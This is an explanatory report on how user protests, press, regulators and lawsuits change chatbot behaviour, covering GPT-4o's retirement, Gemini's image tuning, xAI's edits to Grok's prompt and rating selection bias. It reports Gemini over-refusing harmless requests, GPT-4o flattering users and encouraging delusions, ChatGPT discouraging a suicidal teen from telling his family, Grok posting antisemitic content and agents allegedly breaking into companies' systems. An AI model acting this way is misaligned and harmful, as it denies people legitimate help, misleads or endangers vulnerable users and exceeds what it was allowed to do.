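Tests about values can last just as long. In November 2025, OpenAI reported GPT-5.1's results on tests it had recently introduced for mental health and emotional reliance. For GPT-5.3 Instant, it added simulated conversations that change with the model's answers, partly because models were scoring near the maximum on older tests. It ran the same kind of simulation on GPT-5.5 Instant. Public concern about distressed users reached the company in many ways, so support tickets alone can't account for these tests.

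A test suite made only from complaints can also push later models to grant too many requests. People report harmless requests that a model refused, but those who got help with a harmful request have little reason to report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suite has 90 harmless requests that an old model refused and 10 harmful ones that it granted. A new model that grants everything would pass 90 of the 100 tests and score higher than one that judges both kinds correctly 85% of the time.

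Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it taught Claude when to search the web. Testing only whether Claude searched when it should might have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so Anthropic also included questions Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. It took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to get the balance right.

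## Why did OpenAI bring GPT-4o back, and then retire it?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it for paying users after users protested, and retired it six months later despite more protests. The campaign, known by its hashtag #keep4o, is the clearest case so far of organised users confronting an AI company over a model.

### Removal and return

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). GPT-5's router meant people would no longer have to pick a model from a confusing menu. OpenAI removed eight older models at once. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that there was no transition period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, but developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

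Users filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum with complaints. Some had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The next day, Altman replied on Reddit that OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users, but free users didn't get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement.

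The protest almost certainly caused this reversal. OpenAI changed its mind in about a day and cited the complaints, and Altman said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work was a mistake. OpenAI (2026) later also explained that some paying users had said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

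### A warmer GPT-5

On 15 August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. The model would add small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but its post gave no figures.

Some users disliked the new manner. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had started to appear in responses. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes that a large proportion of users had praised the original GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

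Altman responded to this disagreement by proposing to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more. He called this the "real solution" in a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases*. OpenAI later offered base styles such as Friendly, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

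Settings work well for disagreements about taste, because one person's choice of a chatty model doesn't affect anyone else. They work less well when warmth conflicts with candour. If someone turns warmth up and then asks whether a harmful plan is a good idea, how plainly the model answers depends partly on how much OpenAI lets the setting affect it. OpenAI also chooses the default manner for people who never change the settings.

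### Routing around GPT-4o

Paying users had GPT-4o back, but soon found they didn't always get it. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional. Many campaigners wanted GPT-4o most for these conversations. OpenAI's release notes say that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

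On 27 October, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even when they see it as a companion. OpenAI was making its models warmer in response to complaints while also trying to limit the attachment that had prompted many of them.

Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestreamed session with Altman in late October. He said the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff known as roon wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. The post later disappeared, but it had already become part of the dispute.

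### What the campaigners said

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 of the campaign's English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, including 6% that did both. Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories. Of the 598 replies, 231 were addressed to Altman, who could reverse the decision, and 60 to OpenAI's account.

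Lai also argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a campaign for users' rights. Of the posts explicitly complaining about a loss of choice, 30.6% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. But the whole difference comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced", 16 of which also mentioned rights. The 41 posts with milder complaints about choice mentioned rights no more often than the rest. People who write that a company "forced" something on them may already be thinking in terms of rights, so this is weak evidence that losing the choice set off the campaign.

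Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o. The table shows each reason as a share of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, and each demand as a share of the 27,560 posts that made a demand. A post could count in more than one row.

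| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share | Demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | Explanations and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Manner and quality of its answers | 31% | Restored or continued access | 42% |
| Users' rights | 29% | An end to routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | More control over the choice of model | 20% |
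| Public value and ethics | 25% | An end to the stigmatising of users | 13% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Respect for the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Other | 2% | Fair notice and a proper transition | 12% |

The column of reasons is more trustworthy than the column of demands because Wu has so far checked only the reasons. In a sample of 200 posts, one person's labels agreed moderately to well with the majority labels from five models. Both studies cover only people who used the hashtag, so neither can show what GPT-4o users in general wanted.

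In both studies, attachment to GPT-4o was common but did not account for the whole campaign. Many people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or stop changing the model's behaviour, and restoring access would not have satisfied them. Few were looking for a substitute. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

### Attachment as a reason to complain

Strong attachment to a chatbot seems to be a minority experience. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a British and American survey in which fewer than 10% of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, the highest rate of any age group. But *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to their best human friend.

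Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has since compared how people reacted to changes in Replika and ChatGPT, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). Replika had abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika's forums, and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT's after the launch of GPT-5. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also increased on both. About 15% of those posts on ChatGPT's forums mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

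These figures are based on the wording of posts, not clinical assessments, and Reddit users may react more strongly than most people. Some of the negative ChatGPT posts were probably about broken workflows or usage limits. The study still shows that people can grieve for a general assistant much as they do for a product sold as a companion, though less often.

Attachment also affects which complaints a company receives. Someone who is attached to a model has little reason to complain until the company changes it, and may not be satisfied by a replacement even if it does better on every test. A warmth setting could not meet the complaint of one campaigner, who had named their version of GPT-4o Rui and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

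### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Campaigners often said GPT-4o's successors were cold and had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote 14 emotional conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI, and ran each one five times with every model. An automated judge scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

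| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the newer models were significantly better at recognising that someone was in danger and significantly worse at holding back advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

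However, the study is a poor test of what the campaigners had noticed. It used GPT-5-mini through the API, whereas most campaigners were comparing GPT-4o with the main GPT-5 models in ChatGPT. Every model was also instructed to "be warm, helpful, and honest", which could have hidden differences in the models' default warmth. The first author's company makes the automated judge and had not yet checked its scores against human experts' scores.

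The campaigners seem to have been right about GPT-5's tone, since OpenAI agreed that it had been too formal and changed it. They may have been wrong to call this a loss of empathy, if empathy means recognising and acknowledging what someone feels. They would also have found it hard to notice that safety had improved, because a person in crisis can feel that a model is cold but may not realise that a warmer one has missed the danger.

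### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that the improvements users had asked for were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

OpenAI did not say how many people 0.1% was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated about 100,000 from an estimated 100 million daily users. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* used weekly users to reach around 800,000, which probably overstates the daily figure.

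The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. Only paying users had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If, hypothetically, one in twenty ChatGPT users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. That share is still small, partly because OpenAI had hidden the model in a submenu and sent some of its most personal conversations to other models.

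OpenAI also had a reason that it left out of its announcement, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. Officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. The Journal cited people briefed on the decision. Altman had already acknowledged the harm in October, so the account is plausible, but it doesn't show how much this reason mattered compared with the low usage.

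More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. In a press release of 10 February, the campaign called for restored access, a signed apology for broken promises and silent rerouting, and public release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it (#keep4o, 2026). In another release, #keep4o described GPT-4o as an accessibility tool that helped people connect with others, and cited Lai's study as proof that losing the model caused "neurological" bereavement, although Lai had studied posts on X and measured nothing neurological.

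OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but individual subscribers got no extension. Some of them tried to rebuild their companions through the API. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. As of August 2026, the newest fixed snapshot still available dated from November 2024, before the updates that made GPT-4o notoriously sycophantic.

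### What the protest won

In response to the protest, OpenAI gave paying users six more months with GPT-4o and made GPT-5 warmer. The protest also contributed to the style settings and to the personalities of later models. The change to GPT-5's default manner affected everyone who used ChatGPT, not only subscribers, and that included people who had preferred it as it was.

The campaigners didn't get permanent access, the model's weights or an end to the routing. They got fifteen days' notice rather than none, but many of them didn't consider that the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3. It didn't say whether the GPT-4o protest was the reason for the longer notice.

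*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed a way to end people's relationships with AI companions. OpenAI's staff did at least discuss how to announce the retirement respectfully, and the company consulted its council of well-being experts about users who were attached to its models.

### Respecting a choice or yielding to attachment

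OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 can look like simple respect for its customers. They knew the model well, some had built their work around it, and OpenAI had removed it without warning. OpenAI restored it, made its replacement more like what they wanted, and retired GPT-4o only after few people were still choosing it.

But OpenAI had also helped create the demand by training GPT-4o on users' preferences. Some of those users became attached to the model and campaigned for its return. OpenAI restored it for paying users, even though it had acknowledged days before launching GPT-5 that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

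A preference can be worth respecting even if a product helped create it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. De Freitas argues that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can give people real support. But people whom GPT-4o had helped and people whose delusions it had encouraged might ask for it back in much the same words. OpenAI could judge from the strength of the protest how much people wanted the model, but not how many of them were better off with it.

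Neither explanation fits the final retirement well. If OpenAI had simply been yielding to attachment, the protesters should have won at least another delay in February, when they were posting more than ever. If respect for users' choices had come first, paying adults would have kept the option Altman had promised them in October. In August, OpenAI could satisfy the protesters by continuing to run a model it already had. By February, far fewer people were using GPT-4o, and OpenAI had a replacement it considered warm enough and stronger reasons to worry about harm.

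## What do press coverage, politicians and courts change?

GPT-4o's users campaigned for it themselves, but journalists, politicians and courts can also act for people who have never used a product. In March 2025, a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son that he shouldn't take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She hadn't complained to OpenAI because she couldn't find a contact number. Her complaint appears in Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*, which is based on documents the site got from the FTC under freedom of information law.

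Very few cases reach regulators. The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, when the product had around 700 million weekly users, and some of the complaints were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Even if all 93 complaints had come from this group, only about one in 6,000 of them would have complained.

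Adding 93 ratings to the million used to train a reward model would barely change it. Outside pressure works instead by bringing a few serious cases to the attention of executives, who can rewrite a prompt, switch off a feature or hold back a release. But executives can't judge from a few cases how common a fault is or how large a change it needs, so they can easily overcorrect.

### Google's images of people, February 2024

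Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, pictures it had made spread widely on social media. Gizmodo (2024) reported that people were angry about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people on 22 February, the same week the pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

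The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, so a request for football players might produce people of several ethnicities. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

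The faults people complained about were therefore overcorrections themselves. Google's response went too far in the other direction for a while, because the pause blocked pictures that nobody objected to. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should fulfil, but during the pause it could not draw any veterinarian. Google switched the feature off within days and started bringing it back about six months later, in late August 2024, first for paying users.

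The public reaction almost certainly caused the pause, since Google acted within the week, admitted the mistake and thanked users for their feedback. It had less effect on Google's stated values. Raghavan still wanted Gemini to show a range of people when a request didn't specify what kind, and to put accuracy first when someone asked for a particular kind of person or a historical setting. Google made no concession to critics who disliked the first policy.

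### xAI's changes to Grok, 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, so anyone who dislikes an answer can complain to Musk directly.

Outsiders can follow the changes to Grok's system prompt because xAI started publishing its prompts after an earlier scandal. In May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said it would make its prompts public (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). That February, users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI had removed it.

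The next dispute began in June, when Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Another user complained that Grok was too progressive. Gold reported in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that Musk called the answer "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although Grok had cited government sources. Within three days, Musk promised a major update. He also asked people on X to send "divisive facts" for training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions.

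xAI changed the prompt less than three weeks after Musk's complaint, then changed it several more times in ten days.

| Date (2025) | What had just happened | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Musk had promised to fix Grok's reliance on the media | Told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid well-substantiated claims that are "politically incorrect" |
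| 8 July | Grok had praised Hitler and insulted people with Jewish surnames | Removed the "politically incorrect" line and paused Grok's replies |
| 11 July | Grok's answers had moved to the left | Told Grok not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media |
| 15 July | Grok 4, a new model, had looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own | Told Grok 4 to rely on its own analysis, and brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers |

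The reversal on 8 July came two days after xAI added the line. By then, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", Poland was planning to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey had blocked some access to the chatbot, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The line may not have been the only cause of this behavior. In its apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update late on 7 July had brought back outdated instructions. The Decoder reports that these instructions made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

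The New York Times measured the effect of these edits by asking Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey. It recreated older versions of Grok with the prompts xAI had used at the time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok, when asked about political violence, said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt, but said under the July prompt that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

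The removal on 8 July was an overcorrection that moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and xAI moved them back within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. On 8 July, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

The edits were also imprecise. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy. But they had moved it to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This suggests that most of the slant came from the prompt and not from training, which is why xAI could reverse it so fast.

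Reports differ on what Grok 4's own prompt contained after the 15 July edits. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes the "politically incorrect" line from that prompt, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the line was removed. Both report that the prompt instructed Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs, the change Willison considered most relevant.

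Google and its critics agreed that an image of a Black Nazi soldier was a mistake. At xAI, the dispute was about what counts as bias, and the complaints that led the company to change Grok's prompt in early July were the ones Musk shared. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reported that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. Under pressure from governments and the press, xAI removed an instruction within a day, but it restored a similar one a week later.

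### Complaints about harm to vulnerable users

Both of those disputes ended within weeks. Pressure over chatbots and mental health has been building since early 2025, through regulators and courts as well as the press.

The FTC keeps consumer complaints in a database that it shares with other law enforcement agencies. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported that the database held about 200 complaints about major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint, but it uses them to decide what to investigate. A spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using the complaints to investigate any AI service, so there is no clear evidence that they changed a model.

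The complaints also conflict. One person in Florida wrote that ChatGPT had simulated "deep emotional intimacy" without any warning, and asked for limits on emotionally immersive AI. Another wrote that they shook uncontrollably and couldn't eat when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and that a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. Neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify such accounts. If they are accurate, a regulator would have reason to worry both about warm chatbots and about removing them.

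State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, first made their demands by letter. In August 2025, 44 of them told a dozen companies to stop their chatbots from having sexually inappropriate conversations with children. The letter cited internal Meta documents that allowed Meta's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen companies about sycophancy and delusional answers.

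A month later, Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to customisable characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit by a state. By May, some companies had begun to change their practices in case they were investigated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The threat of legal action can thus change a product without a verdict, but such changes are hard to trace because companies rarely give the threat as their reason.

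### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The best-known private case concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical help. His parents sued OpenAI in August. By October 2026, dozens of private suits were pending. California courts have combined many of them into one proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

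Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become too agreeable, as PPC Land reports. Florida prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation in May, after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the man who shot people at Florida State University in 2025. Less than two weeks after Florida sued, OpenAI confirmed that a coalition of other states was investigating it. New York and California lead that investigation, which covers OpenAI's impact on children, older people and other vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

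Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped or failed to discourage people who were planning suicide or violence. They also treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated people to keep them using the product. Some of the claims, such as those about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, don't concern vulnerable users.

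In a statement reproduced in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It acknowledged that no system can be perfect and promised further safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

What a court could change depends on what the plaintiffs ask for:

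- Florida wants civil penalties, damages and an order that would stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.
- The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).
- Texas, which sued on 23 October, wants OpenAI to block minors and to get approval for every new model from an evaluator appointed by the court.

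The Texas request would give an outsider a veto over releases, which no rating or petition has done. It would also shut out teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework and have never been harmed. Politics may also affect which companies and harms end up in court, whether or not the allegations are true. Seven of the eight states that sued together have Republican attorneys general. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

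Most of the states' case rests on consumer protection law, and the central charge is that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it wasn't. A company could respond to that charge by making the model safer or by making fewer promises about it. Only making the model safer would change its values, so a settlement's terms matter more than its size. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That case was about social media, but it shows that states can win product changes as well as money.

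### Protections before and after the lawsuits

Some of OpenAI's protections came too early for a lawsuit to have caused them.

| Date | Legal action | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | The head of safety systems tells colleagues about work to protect vulnerable users |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 validates users less and pushes back against delusions |
| Late August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue | OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations |
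| September to November 2025 | More families sue | OpenAI searches conversations for signs of self-harm, and can alert parents |
| June 2026 | Florida sues and other states investigate | |
| August 2026 | | ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Nine more states sue | |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the early work to several sources, including the failed April 2025 update, users' disturbing conversations that reached OpenAI through emails and online posts, and a study OpenAI had run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that study, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Public reactions therefore helped change GPT-5, but so did research that OpenAI had started in 2024 to find out how a new voice feature affected people.

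The later measures match the Raine case more closely. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. By November, the company was searching for those signs too, and parents could get an alert if their child indicated plans to self-harm. ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from telling his family, so an alert to parents addresses one of the most troubling facts in the case. This is fairly strong evidence that the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, influenced which protections OpenAI built, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have built nothing without it.

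Long conversations remained a problem. In October 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 couldn't pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had made meaningful improvements in this area.

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, two months after Florida sued and two months before eight more states did. The later suits therefore didn't prompt the release, although Florida's suit and the multistate investigation may have hastened it. OpenAI had planned a more restrictive model for teenagers since at least November 2025. The Associated Press notes that the eight states' allegations may all concern the period before the teen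 version. The states answered that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media reported in October 2026 that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

Character.AI made a more drastic change in November 2025, after several families had sued, when it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Kentucky sued later, so private suits may have influenced the decision more than the state did.

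These protections involve choices about values. An alert puts a teenager's safety ahead of their privacy, and some teenagers may confide less if they know their parents could be told. Treating minors differently also lets a company respond to parents and attorneys general without making the model more cautious for adults, a change many GPT-4o users had objected to.

### Legal duties to handle complaints

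Most of this pressure works because a company fears bad publicity or a court order. China and the European Union also provide for complaints in their AI laws, but only China's rules require the company to answer them.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 15 requires providers to set up a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and the time limits they choose, deal with complaints promptly, and tell people the result. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. A provider may therefore have to change its model after a complaint draws attention to illegal content.

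The state decides which content is illegal. Article 4 bans material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity, and requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". A user who complains that a chatbot is too cold is entitled to an answer, but the company doesn't have to make the chatbot warmer.

The EU's AI Act lets people and businesses complain to regulators. Article 85, which applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, allows any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant doesn't need to have used the system. The authority must take the complaint into account in its inspections and other checks, but Article 85 does not require the company to offer a complaint form or reply to anyone. Under Article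 89, businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the EU's AI Office if they believe the model's provider has broken the rules.

A complaint under Article 85 has to be about a breach of the Act, which excludes most of what people dislike about chatbots. Flattery, for example, would qualify only if it broke a specific rule, such as the ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

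## Who complains, and who is not heard?

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 90% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time, giving 450 thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users rate 3% of the time, giving 300 thumbs-down. The company sees 750 ratings, 60% of them positive, and could easily conclude that 40% of answers leave users dissatisfied, when the true figure is 10%.

This is selection bias, the error that arises when people who respond differ systematically from those who don't. It also affects petitions and support tickets, but is easiest to calculate for ratings.

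### What ratings reveal about satisfaction

Let *q* be the share of answers that satisfy, *a* the rate at which satisfied users rate, and *b* the rate at which dissatisfied users do. Then:

share of ratings that are positive = *qa* ÷ [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*]

Only the ratio of *b* to *a* matters. In the example, good answers outnumber bad ones by 9 to 1, but dissatisfied users are six times as likely to rate, so thumbs-up outnumber thumbs-down by only 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 to 1, or 60% of ratings. That share would still be 60% with ten million answers.

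A company sees its users' ratings but not how likely satisfied users are to rate compared with dissatisfied ones, so the same share of positive ratings can reflect very different levels of satisfaction. In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, 79.8% of ratings were positive. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, about 92% of all conversations would have satisfied the user. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate, only about 66% would have.

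It isn't even clear which group rates more readily. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) assume that dissatisfied users do. They cite a deployed system whose ratings implied a quality of 34%, compared with a corrected figure of 83%. By the formula above, dissatisfied users of that system would have been about nine times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. But the 83% is itself an estimate from their earlier publication.

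Online reviews, by contrast, lean positive. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, 2020) examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the study's authors teaches, people with favourable opinions were much more likely to write a review than those with negative or moderate ones. Moderate opinions are probably scarce in chatbot feedback too, since someone who finds an answer merely adequate has little reason to click. The positive lean may not carry over, because a reviewer is advising other shoppers about something they chose to buy, while a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-down is giving the company private feedback in the middle of a task.

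A company's feedback form also affects the ratio of complaints to praise. Frik and colleagues found that companies with feedback forms in their AI products almost always used them to ask for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail.

Selection bias does less damage when a company compares two versions of a model in an A/B test. If dissatisfied users are more likely to rate than satisfied ones by the same ratio for both versions, the version that satisfies more people still gets a higher share of positive ratings. The comparison fails when a change to the model also changes who rates. Suppose the old version satisfies users 90% of the time, and dissatisfied users are six times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Then 60% of its ratings are positive. The new version satisfies users only 88% of the time, but it annoys people so much that many leave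 without rating, and dissatisfied users are now only twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Its ratings would be 79% positive.

### When a few people supply most of the ratings

Some people also rate far more often than others. If ten out of 100 users each rate ten times as often as the rest, those ten supply 100 ratings for every 90 from the others, or about 53% of the total.

This matters when frequent raters want something different from other users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of frequent raters prefer a warmer model to a more candid one, while 40% of everyone else does. Then 43% of users prefer the warmer model, but 56% of ratings favour it. A company that followed the ratings would choose the warmer model, even though most users prefer the more candid one.

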